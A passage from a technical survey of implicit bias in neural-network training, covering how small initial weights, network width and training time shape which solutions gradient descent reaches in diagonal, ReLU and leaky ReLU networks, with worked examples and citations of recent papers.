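Suppose the endpoint has an ℓ1 norm of 1.1, 10 per cent above the minimum. To fit the label, it must have β₁ = 0.1 and other coefficients that add up to 1, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Each of the others is then 10⁻⁴. The ratio β₁/β_i = e^(0.1ν) is therefore 1,000, so e^ν = 10³⁰. Hence α² = 0.1/10³⁰ = 10⁻³¹, and α is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A larger α would leave the norm further above the minimum.

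Even at this scale, the first coefficient accounts for only a tenth of the prediction, because there are ten thousand others, each a thousandth of its size.

Replacing 0.9 by 1 − ε and 10,000 by k gives a threshold of

α = √ε · (εk)^(−1/(2ε)).

Any guarantee that covers all data sets must therefore have an exponent of order 1/ε. This is not an effect of sample size, because n = 1 throughout.

If training instead ended at the weights nearest to their starting values, the error in the penalty would be only of order α. For d = 10,000, B = 1 and a 10 per cent tolerance, α = 5 × 10⁻⁴ would then be nearly small enough for every data set.

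At depth three, α can be much larger. The penalty lies between ‖β‖₁ − (3/2)αΣ|β_i|^(2/3) and ‖β‖₁, and the sum is at most d^(1/3)‖β‖₁^(2/3). For the same d, B and tolerance, these bounds guarantee success on every data set once α is below about 0.003. For the single training point above, the exact threshold at depth three is about 0.005, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at depth two.

### More samples permit larger weights

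Woodworth and colleagues tested the effect of the sample size n in sparse regression. The inputs were Gaussian, and the labels came from a coefficient vector with r non-zero entries of size 1/√r, plus noise of variance 0.01. The ℓ1 solution predicts well once n is of order r log d, whereas the ℓ2 solution needs n of order d. For each n, they looked for the largest α at which the trained model's error on new data stayed below 0.025.

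When n was close to the smallest number of samples for which even the ℓ1 solution succeeds, α had to be extremely small. With only slightly more samples, a much larger α was enough, whereas a threshold like e^(−Θ(n)) would shrink as n grew. This is probably because each new sample rules out some interpolators, including those that spread their coefficients widely with little increase in ℓ1 norm, as in the single-point example.

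They repeated the experiment with deeper models. They compared depths using α^D, the initial scale of the coefficients, because the same α gives a different coefficient scale at each depth. Depth three already allowed nearly optimal sparse regression from reasonable starting scales, and greater depth helped further.

### Matrices and later bounds

The same competition takes place between the eigenvalues of a matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* illustrates it with a model W = UUᵀ, where every entry of the target matrix is known and U starts at α times the identity. A positive eigenvalue μ of the target appears in W as

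σ(t) = α²μ/(α² + (μ − α²)e^(−2μt)),

which rises sharply around t = ln(1/α)/μ. When the largest eigenvalue μ₁ emerges, the next one, μ₂, is represented only at a size of about α^(2δ), with δ = 1 − μ₂/μ₁.

When all entries are known, training eventually fits every eigenvalue, so α affects the order in which they emerge but not the endpoint. The order can matter when entries are missing, because training may fit the known entries before the next eigenvalue emerges. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* argues that, under some assumptions, training from vanishing weights follows a greedy algorithm that fits the data as well as it can with a rank-one matrix, then allows rank two if that is not enough, and so on.

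For three or more layers, the paper proves a similar result about early training when the initialisation is a multiple of the identity. The dependence on α is much weaker than at depth two, so the preference for low rank is more likely to appear at practical scales. This agrees with the comparison of two weights, where the slower weight is of order α^δ at depth two and of order α in deeper models.

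*Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) gives sharp bounds on how the error depends on the initial scale for diagonal networks of depth two. The bounds show that the endpoint of training approaches a solution of least ℓ1 norm, whereas earlier results concerned only the endpoint's norm. The paper also identifies which solution training approaches when several share the least ℓ1 norm.

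*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) gives tight upper and lower bounds for different depths. Convergence to the ℓ1 solution is slow at depth two and better from depth three on. The lower bounds rule out loose proofs as the explanation for the slow convergence at depth two. In the single-point example, the slower coefficients at depth two add up to about 10,000 α^(0.2) once α is small enough for the first coefficient to dominate. Reducing that total tenfold requires making α 100,000 times smaller.

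### Tracing the exponent for ReLU networks

In the orthogonal ReLU problem, a rate gap that shrinks like 1/n arises naturally. Suppose all labels are ±1 and n₊ of them are positive. After early alignment, a positive neuron that is active on every positively labelled input grows at rate √n₊/n. One that is inactive on a single such input grows at rate √(n₊ − 1)/n. The relative gap is

δ = 1 − √(1 − 1/n₊) ≈ 1/(2n₊).

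If both neurons start with length α, keeping the slower one's length below ε requires roughly α ≤ ε^(2n₊), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. With 50 positive labels and ε = 0.1, α can be at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Town and colleagues use the same picture to find the order in which neurons grow. They write a neuron's length as a power of α and measure time in units of ln(1/α). The exponent starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate between jumps, and the neuron reaches ordinary size when the exponent reaches zero. At the first jump, the exponent of a slower neuron is exactly its δ. Their main theorem describes the limit α → 0, so it gives no threshold in terms of n.

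Boursier and colleagues do not derive their rough threshold of e^(−Θ(n))/√m in any single step of their proof. In their appendix, they fix a small constant, written ζ here to distinguish it from the tolerance ε, and then assume that α is small enough for each later inequality to hold. One condition limits ζ to about a quarter of the rate gap, so that the slower neurons stay small while the fastest group fits its labels. (The printed definition of the gap lacks a factor of 1/n², which a later inequality requires.) For labels of ±1 split almost evenly, this limit is about 1/(4n).

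Wherever the proof requires a power such as α^ζ to be small, α must then be exponentially small in n. For example, at the end of the third phase, the mass of the negative group is within α^(ζ/29) of its final value, and making this error less than 0.1 requires α below 10^(−116n). The final bound on the distance to a minimal-norm interpolator involves α^(ζ/240), and making that factor less than 0.1 would require α below 10^(−960n). Both thresholds are e^(−Θ(n)), but the constants in the exponents come from the proof technique.

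Another inequality leads to an even smaller threshold. While the first group grows, the proof bounds the combined output of the m other neurons, and it needs

4mg²α^(2ζ) ≤ √(2|D₊|) · α^(ζ/4),

where αg is the length of the longest initial input vector, so g is about √d. Solving for α gives roughly (md)^(−16n/7), leaving out constants inside the power. The width is now inside a power that grows with n. For random starting directions, the theorem needs a width exponential in n, which turns this threshold into e^(−Θ(n²)). The estimate e^(−Θ(n))/√m is therefore more generous than the inequalities as written.

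The exponent also depends on the labels. In general, the gap between the two rates is about y²/(2Σy_k²), where y is the smallest positive label and the sum is over all positive labels. If one positive label is 0.1 and the others are 1, the gap is about a hundred times smaller than with equal labels, so the exponent is about a hundred times larger. The proof also requires |D₊| and |D₋| to differ, but their difference can be arbitrarily small. A threshold of e^(−Θ(n)) therefore assumes that the labels have comparable sizes and that |D₊| and |D₋| are not nearly equal.

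Boursier and colleagues write that an exponential dependence on the sample size n is common in work on implicit bias, and cite Woodworth and colleagues. But the exponent in that paper's theorem contains the dimension d, not n. Although orthogonal inputs require d ≥ n, this does not convert a bound in d into a bound in n, especially since diagonal networks only need initial weights that are polynomially small in d.

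The conditions differ in what stands in the exponent and in whether they are known to be necessary.

| Setting | Sufficient α | In the exponent | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, depth two | ε^(1/δ) | Rate gap | Yes |
| Two weights, depth three | about εδ | Nothing that varies | Yes |
| Diagonal network, theorem of Woodworth and colleagues | exp(−d/(εB)), with a second condition | Dimension and tolerance | No, a power of d is enough |
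| Diagonal network, entropy bound | √(B/e) · d^(−(1+1/ε)/2) | Tolerance | An exponent of order 1/ε is |
| Orthogonal ReLU network, estimate by Boursier and colleagues | e^(−Θ(n))/√m | Sample size, through the rate gap | Not proved |

### How much the slower ReLU neurons add to the norm

Keeping the slower neurons small is a stricter requirement than keeping the norm close to its minimum. Suppose there are 50 positive labels, all equal to 1, and the network fits them using only neurons that each miss one point, with each point missed by the same share of the total mass. A neuron of mass one outputs 1/√49 = 1/7 on each of its 49 points. If the total mass is M, each point receives (49/50) × M/7, so M must be 50/7, or about 7.14. This is only 1 per cent above the minimum of √50, or about 7.07, although none of the neurons points in the optimal direction. Reducing α to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to suppress these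 neurons would therefore lower the norm by only about 1 per cent.

Neurons that miss many points raise M further. If each misses 25 of the 50, the same calculation gives M = 10, which is 41 per cent above the minimum. These neurons grow at only 71 per cent of the fastest rate, so a fully active neuron would easily outgrow any one of them. But in a very wide network with random starting directions, they outnumber the fully active neurons by about 10¹⁴ to one. At constant growth rates, the fully active neurons must lengthen by a factor of about 10²⁴ before their total mass catches up.

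This rough calculation suggests that very wide networks may need α to be exponentially small in n even to come within a fixed percentage of the minimal norm. The experiments by Boursier and colleagues do not test this, because their networks had at most 200 neurons.

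## How many neurons are needed to reach the minimal norm

On orthogonal data, gradient flow can reach the minimal norm only if the network starts with one suitable neuron for the positive labels and one for the negative labels. With random directions, this takes a width exponential in n. This requirement is separate from the one on weight size, and no choice of α can make up for a missing direction, because α changes only the neurons' initial lengths.

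### The chance of a suitable neuron

The network can fit every positive label with minimal norm only if some neuron has a positive output weight and starts active on all n₊ positively labelled inputs. This is because, when the inputs are orthogonal, training never makes a neuron active on an input where it started inactive. The inner products of a Gaussian vector with orthonormal inputs are independent, and each is positive with probability one half. The output weight is also positive with probability one half, so a given neuron meets both conditions with probability 2^(−(n₊+1)).

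For n = 100 with 50 labels of each sign, the chance that a given neuron is suitable for the positive labels is 2⁻⁵¹, or about one in 2.3 × 10¹⁵. The network also needs a suitable neuron for the negative labels. A width of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ gives a 50 per cent chance of having both, and 8.3 × 10¹⁵ gives a 95 per cent chance. In a network of a million neurons, the chance of having a suitable neuron for the positive labels is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

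Boursier and colleagues expected in 2022 that narrower networks would still fit the data, but with more kinks and a larger norm, after passing one saddle per kink. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, proved that such networks miss the minimal norm. Let n* be the larger of n₊ and n₋. If the starting directions are uniformly random, training misses the minimal norm with probability at least

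1 − m·2^(−n*),

whatever the size of the initial weights. If no label is zero, n* is at least n/2, so any width far below 2^(n/2) is too small. For a million neurons and 50 labels of each sign, the probability of a miss is at least 1 − 10⁻⁹.

Adding a penalty λ|θ|² to the loss does not activate a neuron that is inactive on x_k, because the penalty shrinks the negative number w_j·x_k exponentially towards zero but never makes it positive. The theorem therefore also covers training with a weak penalty, where the best network still needs one neuron active on all the examples with positive labels and another active on all those with negative labels.

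### Counting the regions of weight space

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues also studied general data. They asked how wide a network must be before most of its weight space is free of bad local minima of the penalised loss

(1/n) Σ_k (h(x_k) − y_k)² + λ|θ|².

Activation cones are regions of weight space in which the sign of every a_j and of every w_j·x_k is fixed. Within a cone, the network's outputs are linear in the vectors β_j = a_j w_j, and for balanced neurons the penalty equals 2λΣ|β_j|, so the problem is convex. A local minimum within a cone is therefore the best point in that cone, but it can be worse than the best point overall if the cone lacks the activation patterns that the best network uses.

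There is a best network with at most n + 1 non-zero neurons, each with a different pattern. A cone that includes all of these patterns contains that network, because the other neurons can be set to zero. The question is then how many random patterns one must draw to get up to n + 1 particular ones. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random purchases it takes to complete a set of coupons.

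If there are q possible patterns, m draws miss a given one with probability (1 − 1/q)^m, which is at most e^(−m/q). The chance of missing any of the n + 1 is then at most (n + 1)e^(−m/q), which is below ε if

m ≥ q ln((n + 1)/ε).

At such widths, all but a fraction ε of the cones contain a global minimum and no worse local minimum. Counting the sign of the output weight, q is at most

4 Σ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to d − 1,

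where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. This gives the condition that m must exceed roughly min(2ⁿ, n^d), up to the logarithm.

The input dimension strongly affects how many neurons are enough. For 100 points with d = 3, there are at most 19,804 patterns, and about 183,000 neurons are enough for ε = 0.01, whereas 100 orthogonal points have 2¹⁰¹ patterns. For orthogonal data with balanced labels, the general theorem requires more neurons than necessary, since two suitable neurons are enough and the threshold is near 2^(n/2). If all labels but one share a sign, n* is n − 1, and the necessary width is close to the sufficient one.

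Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues checked the threshold on small problems. Using Gaussian inputs and labels from a ten-neuron network, they sampled 100 cones at a time and solved the convex problem in each. The share of cones with a global minimum approached one once the width exceeded the number of patterns. Below that width, around a tenth of the cones had spurious (non-global) local minima. On orthogonal inputs, nearly every cone without a global minimum had a spurious local minimum.

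Without the penalty, any interpolator is a global minimum, and the width requirement is much weaker. The paper cites a result by Karhadkar and colleagues that a width of order n/d leaves only a small fraction of cones with spurious minima. Both results count all cones equally, although a random start is more likely to land in a large cone than a small one. Neither result determines where gradient flow goes, and the 2025 paper gives an example with correlated data in which small initial weights lead to a fit whose norm is not minimal, at any width.

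### Fitting the data takes about log n neurons

Reaching zero loss is far easier than reaching minimal norm. For zero loss, the network only needs each point to activate some neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the point's label, whereas minimal norm requires one neuron that is active on all the positively labelled points.

This condition is necessary for orthogonal inputs. If no positive neuron starts active on a positively labelled x_k, none ever becomes active there, so h(x_k) stays at or below zero. The condition is also sufficient. While h(x_k) is below y_k, every positive neuron active on x_k increases its output there, and h(x_k) can reach y_k only if at least one positive neuron is active. At least one positive neuron therefore always remains active on x_k, and the loss keeps falling.

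A random neuron meets the condition for a given point with probability 1/4, so the probability that some point has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. With 100 points, 33 neurons bring this below one per cent. Dana and colleagues proved that a width of order log n is necessary and sufficient in the orthogonal case.

Their theorem also covers inputs with small inner products. For random inputs, the proof needs a dimension d of order n², but their experiments suggest a much lower dimension is enough. In 100 dimensions, with widths proportional to log n, training almost always reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 points and almost never with more than 3,100. The critical number of points grew in proportion to d.

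The theorem holds at any initial scale but does not bound the norm that training reaches. At n = 100, networks with about 33 to about 10¹⁵ neurons provably fit the data but very probably miss the minimal norm, and no bound was known on how far they exceed it.

### An algorithm that predicts the next neuron

Town and colleagues filled this gap in 2026 for initial weights that shrink to zero. They found the limit of the whole training path and showed that a short algorithm computes it from the labels and the starting activation patterns, without training.

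The algorithm uses the time units and exponents introduced earlier, with t = τ ln(1/α) and

|w_j| = α^(ℓ_j),

where ℓ_j falls from 1 to 0 as the neuron grows to ordinary size. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) For an aligned small neuron,

dℓ_j/dτ = −|D_j|.

As α → 0, turning towards a new direction and the final rise to full size each take a vanishing fraction of the time unit, so in the limit both happen instantly.

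For each neuron, let S_j be the set of points on which it starts active and whose labels have the same sign as a_j. Let U be the set of points not yet fitted. Initially U contains every point and every ℓ_j is 1. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For each neuron still near zero, compute its rate r_j = (1/n)√(Σ y_i²), summing over the points in both S_j and U.
2. Find the neuron with the smallest ℓ_j/r_j. It activates after that much time.
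3. Reduce the exponent of every other small neuron by its own rate multiplied by the elapsed time.
4. Give the activated neuron the mass n·r_j and the direction that fits all its points in U exactly. Remove those points from U.

It stops when no remaining neuron can reduce the loss. An activated neuron never changes again, because all the points on which it is active are now fitted.

Because the exponents retain past growth, a neuron that shares points with the one that has just activated grows more slowly but may still activate next.

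### Four points and three neurons by hand

Take four orthonormal points with labels 6, 8, 15 and 9, and three neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A starts active on the points labelled 8 and 15, neuron B on those labelled 6 and 8, and neuron C only on the one labelled 9.

The initial rates are √(8² + 15²)/4 = 4.25 for A, √(6² + 8²)/4 = 2.5 for B, and 9/4 = 2.25 for C. A activates first, at τ = 1/4.25 ≈ 0.235, and fits the labels 8 and 15 with a mass of 17.

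By then B's exponent has fallen to 0.412 and C's to 0.471, so B is closer to activating. But B's rate drops to 6/4 = 1.5 because A has fitted one of its two points. B needs another 0.275 units of time and C needs only 0.209, so C activates first, at τ ≈ 0.444. B activates at τ ≈ 0.510 and fits the label 6.

| τ | Neuron that activates | Labels fitted | Mass added | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
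| 0.235 | A | 8, 15 | 17 | 14.625 |
| 0.444 | C | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.510 | B | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The total mass is 32, compared with 38 for one neuron per point and a minimum of √(6² + 8² + 15² + 9²), or about 20.1. With a fourth neuron active on all four points, the network would have reached this minimum. That neuron's rate would have been about 5.04, so it would have activated first, at τ ≈ 0.199, and left the others nothing to fit.

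The last two activations are only 0.065 units apart. At α = 10⁻⁶ this is a time gap of about 0.9, roughly as long as C takes to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its final mass, so the loss curve would show no clear plateau between the two activations. At α = e⁻⁵⁰⁰ the time gap is about 33.

### What the theorem assumes and how the proof works

Town and colleagues prove that the sped-up path converges to the output of the algorithm as α → 0, uniformly over any bounded time interval that stays away from the jumps. They assume that the inputs are orthonormal, the weights are balanced, every point belongs to some S_j, the sets S_j are nonempty and distinct, and no two neurons tie for the next activation.

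For 100 points with balanced labels, random weights satisfy the conditions on the sets S_j with probability above 99 per cent at widths from 33 to several million. Wider networks are likely to contain two neurons with the same set. For n points, the paper gives an upper limit on the width of about 2^(n/2), but with balanced labels its probability bound gives no useful guarantee near 2^(n/4). Town and colleagues expect that merging neurons with equal sets would remove the upper limit.

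The proof is by induction over the saddles. It shows that between jumps the small neurons stay aligned and grow at the predicted rates. During a jump, it tracks the activating neuron until that neuron has nearly fitted its points. The remaining small neurons then quickly turn to their new directions, which brings the network to the start of the next induction step.

The 2022 proof involved only two activations, which did not interfere with each other. Here, a newly activated neuron may still be active on points that earlier neurons have fitted, so its growth could spoil those fits. Any overshoot on such a point creates an error that pushes the neuron's component along that point back down. Town and colleagues bound this component in terms of the loss on the fitted points, and use the bound to show that the component and the loss both remain small.

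Dana and colleagues had proved a special case, with the number of points going to infinity, in which each neuron is active on its own group of points and neurons never compete. For diagonal linear networks, Berthier, and later Pesme and Flammarion, had described the sequence of activations. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) derives that sequence from a more general class of flows, and *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) finds an exact algorithm for a tensor model. For non-linear networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed describing the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. The theorem of Town and colleagues describes the whole of training for a single hidden layer and orthogonal data.

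### Six neurons and 64 points

Town and colleagues tested the algorithm on 64 orthonormal points in 64 dimensions, using a network of six neurons. They made all the labels positive, because positive and negative labels produce two independent processes whose jumps would overlap in a plot. Six neurons are barely enough for 64 points, since a random start covers all of them only about 37 per cent of the time, even if every output weight is positive.

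The initial weights had size e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. Products of two such numbers are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program stored rescaled weights and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately.

The loss stayed on long plateaus and dropped suddenly at the times the algorithm had predicted. On a logarithmic scale, the neurons' lengths followed straight lines that became less steep whenever another neuron fitted some of their points. The first drop came around step 507,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, this implies a growth rate of about 0.099, so the squares of the labels the first neuron fitted summed to about 40. The expected sum for all 64 labels is 64, so this neuron accounted for well over half of the initial loss.

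### Why the norm stays within a constant factor

The algorithm also gives the final norm. Each activated neuron has a mass equal to the root of the sum of squares of the labels it fits, and ½|θ|² is the sum of these masses. Town and colleagues used this to prove that, with high probability,

½|θ|² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) · max|y_i|.

For labels of ±1 the minimum is √n₊ + √n₋, so the norm that training reaches is at most five times the minimum. If one label is much larger in magnitude than the rest, max|y_i| makes the bound much weaker. For random labels, the root mean square can reportedly replace the maximum.

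To see where the bound comes from, suppose the order of activation had nothing to do with the activation patterns. Each new positive neuron would be active on about half of the positively labelled points that remain, and would fit all of those. With 50 such points, the number left would fall roughly as 25, 12, 6, 3, 1, 0. In general, about log₂ n₊ activations are enough. For labels of ±1, the masses add up to about

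√(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + √(n₊/8) + … = √n₊/(√2 − 1) ≈ 2.41√n₊.

The sum stays proportional to √n₊ because the masses shrink geometrically. The proof allows each step to deviate slightly from an exact halving, which raises the constant to about 2.63. The proof tracks the halving for only the first ¾ log₂ n₊ activations, since random fluctuations matter more when few points remain. At most 2√n₊ points are left after that, and they add at most 2√n₊ to the mass even if each has its own neuron. The total is about 4.63√n₊, which Town and colleagues round up to 5√n₊.

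For 200 points with balanced labels of ±1, the figures are as follows.

| Fit | ½\|θ\|² |
|---|---|
| Minimal norm | 20 |
| Halving estimate | about 48 |
| Proved bound | 100 |
| One neuron per point | 200 |

The order of activation depends on the patterns, because neurons active on more points tend to grow faster. The proof therefore shows that the halving holds for every possible order at once. There are at most m^k ordered choices of the first k neurons, and the proof adds up their failure probabilities.

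This step makes the guarantee purely asymptotic. The theorem requires log m to be much smaller than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, where n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. With the constants in the proof, the stated probability is positive only if there are more than about 10⁴⁷ points of each sign, assuming the network is wide enough to fit them.

The evidence for ordinary sizes is experimental. Town and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers n of points with Gaussian labels, choosing a width proportional to the logarithm of 10,000n. Both the final squared norm and its minimum grew like √n, and their ratio stayed roughly constant.

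### How the norm depends on width

The bound depends on the width only through the condition on log m. Because the proof allows for the worst order of activation, the bound does not reflect the better neurons that could activate first in a wider network. In the experiment with 32 points described earlier, the norm approached the minimum as the width grew. Town and colleagues leave the rate of this decrease as an open problem, because proving it would require tracking how each activation affects the next.

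The algorithm gives a limit on how fast the norm can fall. Suppose there are 50 positive labels, all close to 1. The first positive neuron to activate is the one active on the largest number of positively labelled points. If it is active on k of them, it has mass √k, and the remaining points need a mass of at least √(50 − k). The expected number of neurons with each kind of activation pattern gives a typical value of k.

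| Width m | Points covered by the first neuron | Excess of the positive mass over its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | about 31 | at least 40% |
| 1,000 | about 35 | at least 38% |
| 10⁶ | about 41 | at least 33% |
| 10⁹ | about 45 | at least 26% |
| 10¹² | about 47 | at least 21% |

These figures are lower limits on the excess, so widening a network from a thousand neurons to a million cannot bring it near the minimum. If the first neuron misses even one point, the total mass is at least √49 + √1 = 8, which is 13 per cent above the minimum of √50. The excess disappears only when some neuron covers all 50 points.

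All of this applies in the limit α → 0, where one neuron finishes growing before the next becomes large. At a larger α, neurons with similar rates can grow together and fit the points jointly. In the earlier calculation, neurons that each missed a different one of the 50 points could together fit them all with a mass only 1 per cent above the minimum. If no neuron in the network covers every point, shrinking α further can therefore increase the final norm.

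## Classification, where training time competes with initial scale

In regression, how much the fastest-growing neurons outgrow the rest before the network fits the labels depends on how small the initial weights were. In classification, the weights keep growing as long as training continues, so these neurons can outgrow the rest from any initial scale, although this may take far more training than any computer can do.

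### Margins

Labels are now +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of h(x). Training minimises the average over the data of either the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y_i h(x_i))), or the exponential loss, e^(−y_i h(x_i)). The two losses are nearly equal when small. The weights never converge, but their direction, θ/|θ|, can.

The margin of a network is its smallest value of y_i h(x_i) over the training points. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any prediction. For networks with one hidden layer, the fair comparison is the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by |θ|². Maximising it amounts to solving

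minimise ½|θ|² subject to y_i h(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the minimal-norm problem from regression, with inequality constraints instead of equality constraints. With at least n neurons, the minimum is again the smallest variation norm, now among functions that satisfy y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for all i.

Soudry and colleagues proved that training a linear classifier on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction from every starting point. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, reviews the rates. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t and the length of the weight vector is of order log t. One minus the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log² t, up to slower-varying factors.

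The linear example from the first section shows where the logarithm comes from. The only training point is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and training starts from weights (0, 5). The second weight stays at 5, as in regression, but the first keeps growing and equals ln(1/ε) when the exponential loss is ε. For the first weight to be ten times the second, ε must fall to e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 × 10⁻²².

### Infinitely wide networks

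Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a maximum-margin theorem for the mean-field limit. Their 2018 theorem on global minima does not apply here, because it assumes that the distribution of neurons converges, and under these losses it spreads out without limit. The new theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and exponential losses do.
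- A neuron's output is smooth and homogeneous of degree two in its weights. Squared ReLU neurons qualify, but ordinary ReLU neurons again do not.
- Some infinitely wide network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The starting distribution includes neurons in every direction.
- The share of the total mass in each direction converges, and so does the relative weight of each training point in the gradient.

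Under these assumptions, the limiting network has the largest margin among all functions with variation norm at most one. Chizat and Bach could not prove the last assumption, and the theorem gives neither a training time nor a sufficient width.

The theorem places no condition on c. In regression, by contrast, a mean-field network with a fixed c can keep a bias that depends on c, as we saw with diagonal networks. The difference comes from how the neurons grow. Under the exponential loss, the vector D_j that drives neuron j is a weighted sum of the training inputs on which the neuron is active, with weights proportional to y_i e^(−y_i h(x_i)). These weights shrink as the loss falls, which slows all neurons down. If we rescale time to compensate, each neuron grows exponentially at a rate that depends only on its direction and on the relative weights of the points. Neurons in the best directions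 then outgrow the rest by an ever-increasing factor. The fourth assumption ensures that some neurons start close enough to the best directions. If all neurons start at the same position, they stay together, and the network generally does not reach the maximum margin.

Training only the output weights gives a different result, however long training lasts. The model is then linear in its trained weights, so training maximises the margin for the kernel norm described in the first section instead of the variation norm. In experiments with two-dimensional inputs, Chizat and Bach found smooth decision boundaries when they trained only the output layer and boundaries made of straight pieces when they trained both layers.

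They also proved that the variation norm can exploit hidden structure. Suppose that some projection of the inputs onto r dimensions keeps points of opposite classes at least Δ apart, and that no input is longer than R. Their bound on the test error then scales roughly as

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n

for the classifier with the largest variation-norm margin. The corresponding bound for the kernel classifier has d in place of r, and Δ is then the distance between the classes in the full space.

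The experiment testing this used data with 15 coordinates. The first two placed each point in one of nine small discs on a grid, with each disc assigned a random class, and the other 13 were noise. For these data the exponent is about 2.5 with r = 2 and about 9 with r = 15. Training both layers of a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons gave a lower average test error over 20 runs than training only the output layer. This supports extending the theorem's account to ReLU neurons, which the proof excludes.

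### Networks of finite width

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved less about the endpoint but covered far more networks, including deep ReLU networks without biases. They showed that once the loss is small enough to guarantee that every training point is correctly classified, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. For one hidden layer and the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is ln(1/ℒ)/|θ|², where ℒ is the sum of the losses on the training points. Any direction that the weights approach in the limit is a stationary point of the margin problem, meaning it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

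A stationary point can be far from optimal. For example, suppose there are n orthonormal inputs, all with label +1, and a ReLU network has n positive neurons, each active on a different input. Giving every neuron mass 1 produces an output of 1 on each input and satisfies the first-order conditions, with a total mass of n. A single neuron pointing along the sum of the inputs produces the same outputs with a mass of only √n. With 100 inputs, the first network therefore has a tenth of the largest possible normalised margin.

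If training starts from the worse network, gradient flow stays with it, because with this loss too, ReLU neurons cannot become active on new orthogonal inputs. The exponential width requirement from regression therefore still applies, and training for longer does not make up for a missing neuron.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case in which small initial weights lead to the global maximum of the margin. The network uses leaky ReLU neurons, which keep a small positive slope where a ReLU outputs zero. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x with label y, the set also contains −x with label −y. Here every network with the maximum margin is a linear function, but some stationary points have a smaller margin and a non-linear boundary.

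If the initial weights of a network with m neurons are small enough, gradient flow reaches the maximum margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is about 99.8 per cent for ten neurons. Early in training, symmetry makes the force on each neuron linear, so every neuron turns towards plus or minus the average of y_i x_i. The chance that all the neurons turn the same way is 2^(−(m−1)). Otherwise, the network then behaves like one with two neurons, which Lyu and colleagues proved reaches the maximum margin.

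The last step of the proof deals with the order of the limits. The two-neuron network describes training when α goes to zero before time goes to infinity, while the theorem concerns training forever from a fixed small α. This step connects the two by showing that once the weights are large and point close enough to a local maximum of the margin, they converge to a direction with the same margin. The proof does not specify how small α must be. The result is fragile without symmetry, since adding three points to any separable dataset can make the margin suboptimal.

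On nearly orthogonal data, leaky ReLU networks reach the maximum margin from any initialisation. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, training only the input weights and fixing the output weights at ±1/√m. They assumed that each input's squared length exceeds n times the largest inner product between distinct inputs by a constant factor. Random Gaussian inputs satisfy this when d is of order n², up to a logarithmic factor.

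Under this condition, the margin problem has only one stationary point, where all positive neurons are identical, all negative neurons are identical, and the decision boundary is linear. Gradient flow converges in direction to this point whatever the size of the initial weights. A leaky neuron responds to every training point, so it cannot get stuck as the ReLU neurons did above.

A linear boundary can be undesirable. In one noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, no linear classifier beats guessing, so the theorem implies a test error of 50 per cent.

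The initial scale still affects how soon the weights become simple. Frei and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest of them. For smoothed leaky neurons, they proved that a single step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank to a constant if the initial weights are small enough, and they need only be polynomially small in n, m and d. They also trained ReLU networks of 512 neurons on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which do not satisfy the condition. With TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74.0 in a million steps. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it fell to 3.25, but training and test accuracy were essentially the same.

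### How small the loss has to be

A single training run can show both the kernel bias and the rich bias. Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network initialised with c = 40. It first approached the maximum-margin classifier for its tangent kernel, and much later the maximum-margin classifier for the variation norm. Moroshko and colleagues worked out when this change happens in diagonal linear networks.

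With one training point, their relation follows from the earlier regression formula. Under either loss the gradient is a multiple of x, so in a diagonal network of depth two, training moves along the same curve,

β = 2α² sinh(νx), with ν increasing from zero.

Regression stops when β·x equals the label. Classification with label 1 continues along the curve, and when the exponential loss is ε, β·x equals ln(1/ε). Stopping classification at loss ε therefore gives the same β as a regression with label ln(1/ε). The formula contains β only through β/α², so the direction of β depends only on the ratio

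α²/ln(1/ε).

Training to a smaller loss has the same effect on the direction as starting from smaller weights, but this effect depends on the loss only through its logarithm. If the initial scale α is ten times larger, training has to reach a loss of ε¹⁰⁰ instead of ε to get the same direction.

The earlier regression example had x = (1, 2) and label 2. For classification with label +1, the direction (0.4, 0.8) maximises the ℓ2 margin and (0, 1) maximises the ℓ1 margin. The table gives the loss at which training passes through each of the earlier solutions, with β scaled so that β₁ + 2β₂ = 2.

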